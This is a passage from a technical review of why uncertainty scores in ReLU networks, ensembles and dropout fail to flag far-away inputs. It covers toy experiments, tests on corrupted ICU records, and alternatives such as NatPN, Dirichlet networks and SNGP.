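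Detection fails when the limiting score resembles the scores of familiar inputs. This usually happens with a single network, because its confidence tends to 1 unless classes tie. With an ensemble, it depends on how the networks vote. Suppose familiar inputs typically get a confidence of 0.95. If five networks split 3–2 on a faraway input, the ensemble has a limiting confidence of 0.60 and detects the input easily. If they all agree, the ensemble ranks the input above nearly all familiar ones. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that the link between the limit and the networks' disagreement remained to be explored. They show that once every network has reached its last region, moving farther away will not by itself produce a split.

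The theorem also says nothing about small changes to an input. Attacks around noise images had already defeated ensembles and, on most tasks, dropout.

### Two half-moons

Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the theorem with a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one per class. They train networks with three hidden layers of 25 units (four for dropout) on 500 points, then map each score and the size of its gradient over an area extending well beyond the crescents.

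For a single network, certainty was constant across wide regions that reached the edge of the map, with a band of uncertainty between them along the decision boundary. Temperature scaling only sharpened this band. Class variance was nearly uniform across the map for both dropout and the ordinary ensemble. Mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be, but with dropout this region of low uncertainty extended in a tube into areas without data. This extension was weaker for the ordinary ensemble and almost disappeared for an anchored ensemble.

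An anchored ensemble draws random weights for each member before training and penalises the member for moving away from them. This keeps the members different wherever the data do not force them to agree. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that dropout does worse because methods like it tend to explore variations on one solution, while separately trained networks often find several.

The gradients did not vanish in bands along the decision boundaries. A line parallel to an axis normally leaves such a band eventually, but it stays inside if the boundary is parallel to the same axis. Ulmer and Cinà attribute this exception to zeros in V. With two logits, however, a boundary is parallel to an axis whenever the two entries in that axis's column of V are equal, as in the example with relu(x_1 + x_2) and relu(x_1 − x_2).

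To show that their condition usually holds, they report that V had a zero entry at only about 6.3% of the plotted points for one classifier, all in a single region at the top right. That percentage comes from one small network in two dimensions, and it counts zeros instead of ties. The experiment shows how the scores behave away from the data, but it doesn't measure how many outliers a detector would miss. The AUCs printed with the maps are for telling the two crescents apart, not for OOD detection.

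### Corrupted hospital records

An earlier test on real data came close to the situation in the theorem. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using 588 features computed from the first 48 hours of each stay. The datasets covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital (MIMIC-III) and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States (eICU). To imitate faulty data, they picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and checked whether the models were less certain about the altered records. They repeated this with 100 different features.

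For most models and scores, the AUC fell as the factor grew and ended far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models were more certain about corrupted records than about real ones. This can happen with an ensemble because predictions for real patients are often uncertain, so a unanimous vote on a corrupted record makes it look more familiar than the typical patient. If the members had often split evenly, the AUC would have risen.

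Four methods were exceptions to the trend. Two were simple models of the data that don't predict survival: a probabilistic form of principal component analysis, and an autoencoder, which compresses a record and measures the error in reconstructing it. The third was the anchored ensemble, whose members predicted death slightly less well than those of an ordinary ensemble (AUCs of 83.7% and 84.7% on the Boston data).

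The fourth was Bayes-by-backprop, which learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight during training. Its AUC for predicting death was only 62.8%. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the networks sampled from it disagreed mainly because it had not learned the task, which would make the disagreement of little use to a hospital.

The same study contains failures that the theorem cannot explain. The researchers left certain groups of patients out of training, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and treated them as OOD. The models, even the two data models, could detect only newborns. Patients in the other groups have measurements in the normal range, so the limit does not apply to them. The failure still matters because models trained without emergency admissions were barely better than chance at detecting them as OOD, and their AUC for predicting death in that group was only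 71% to 74%.

When the researchers treated one whole dataset as OOD for models trained on the other, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-backprop did fairly well in one direction and poorly in the other, while the two data models did best in both. Whether an ensemble's members disagree on unfamiliar patients therefore seems to depend on the particular data and training run.

### Training networks to disagree

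If detection depends on a split vote, one can train for it. Jain and colleagues reward an ensemble for disagreeing on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range:

training loss on the data − γ · average variance of the members' predictions on random inputs

The recommended γ is the largest value that does not harm predictions on held-out data. One variant moves each random input one gradient step towards lower variance, then rewards disagreement between the ensemble members at the new point. This resembles ACET, except that it penalizes agreement between members instead of confidence. It gives no certificate, for the same reason as ACET, and it covers only the range from which the random inputs are drawn.

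*Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (2023) penalises small weights, contrary to the usual advice, as long as the members still fit the data. In its experiments, ordinary ensembles remained certain in some regions without data, while the new ensembles became more uncertain wherever inputs left the training domain. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) instead widens a distribution around the weights of an already trained network. Because the widening is symmetric, the method also suits softmax outputs. As in the one-weight example, a wider distribution makes the limiting vote more even.

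Classifiers trained in these ways still consist of ReLU networks, so their four scores converge as they do for other such classifiers. The limit is still a vote, although the training can make an even vote more likely.

Networks that predict a number are different, because no softmax flattens their outputs. If five networks' predictions grow with slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 along the same line, their standard deviation grows as 0.14α without limit. If the same five slopes instead describe the difference between two logits in a classifier, the networks all predict the same class and all four scores indicate certainty, even though the networks disagree more and more about the size of that difference. The variance of the logits would measure this disagreement, but the theorem does not cover that variance.

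However, using logits is not enough by itself. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* suggests that the Dempster–Shafer score, K / (K + sum over k of exp(f_k)), might avoid the problem because it uses logits directly. A high score means uncertainty, but if even one logit grows along the line, the sum tends to infinity and the score to 0, which again means certainty. The score tends to its maximum of 1 only if every logit falls.

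### Methods outside the theorem

Ulmer and Cinà name density models, networks that output Dirichlet distributions, and distance-aware networks as alternatives. Their theorem does not cover these methods, but that does not mean they are reliable.

The clearest guarantee comes from NatPN, the density-based method whose proof uses the same argument about rays. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, multiply the density at the ReLU network's output z by a constant to get an amount of evidence n. The prediction is

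w·(network's prediction) + (1 − w)·(prior prediction), where w = n / (n_prior + n)

This is the same kind of weighted average as in CCU, with the constant n_prior in place of the outlier density. For example, a network with three classes and a uniform prior with n_prior = 1 might assign probability 0.98 to its most likely class. With n = 99 the final confidence is 0.97, and with n = 0.01 it is 0.34, close to the ideal 1/3.

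The proof by Charpentier and colleagues that n tends to 0 far along a ray requires the rows of V to be linearly independent, and the result can fail without this condition. *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization* (2023) constructs a network z = C·relu(Bx) that outputs zero wherever every entry of Bx is negative. Scaling up such an input keeps those entries negative, so z stays at zero and the density never falls. The same problem can arise when only feature d grows, since z does not change if column d of V is zero.

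A Dirichlet output alone does not solve the problem. If a network outputs α_k = exp(f_k) for each class, its predicted probabilities equal those of the softmax, so they tend to certainty as before. If the largest logit tends to infinity, so does the total evidence. *Posterior Network* (2020) avoids this by computing the evidence from densities, but Kopetzki and colleagues found that its model, PostNet, is as vulnerable to small attacks as the other Dirichlet models they tested.

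Unconstrained evidence can also make a detector reject familiar inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a typical input with evidence of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 for three classes. Adding the usual prior count of 1 per class gives the most likely class a probability of only 0.35, so the detector rejects the input as OOD.

Distance-aware networks are designed to keep unfamiliar inputs far from the training data in the network's hidden space. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which limits the size of the weights in a residual network so that distances between hidden representations stay within bounds set by the distances between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes SNGP's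 last layer as an approximate Gaussian process whose variance grows with distance from the training points in the hidden space.

The bound on distances can be weak in a deep network. A residual layer outputs x + g(x). If adding g(x) changes the distance between two inputs by at most half, the layer preserves at least half of it. For ten such layers, the bound guarantees only about a thousandth of the original distance, although the layers may preserve much more.

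The theorem does not cover transformers either, because attention is not piecewise affine and the input is a sequence of word representations with no single feature to scale. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* therefore compares eight methods by experiment on English, Danish and Finnish text. With Danish news as the task and 109 tweets as OOD data, only methods built on the pretrained transformer BERT did visibly better than chance, and an ensemble of LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network, did not. BERT with SNGP was among the models that performed worse at the language tasks themselves. More training data sometimes made the uncertainty scores less useful on OOD text.

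Ulmer and Cinà also left open the cases of GELU networks and data with discrete features. The earlier argument about rays also applies to GELU networks without normalisation layers, so each network still ends up predicting one class unless classes tie. Discrete features, such as blood group or type of admission, cannot grow without limit, so a guarantee for them would have to be based on a direct comparison between the new data and the training data.
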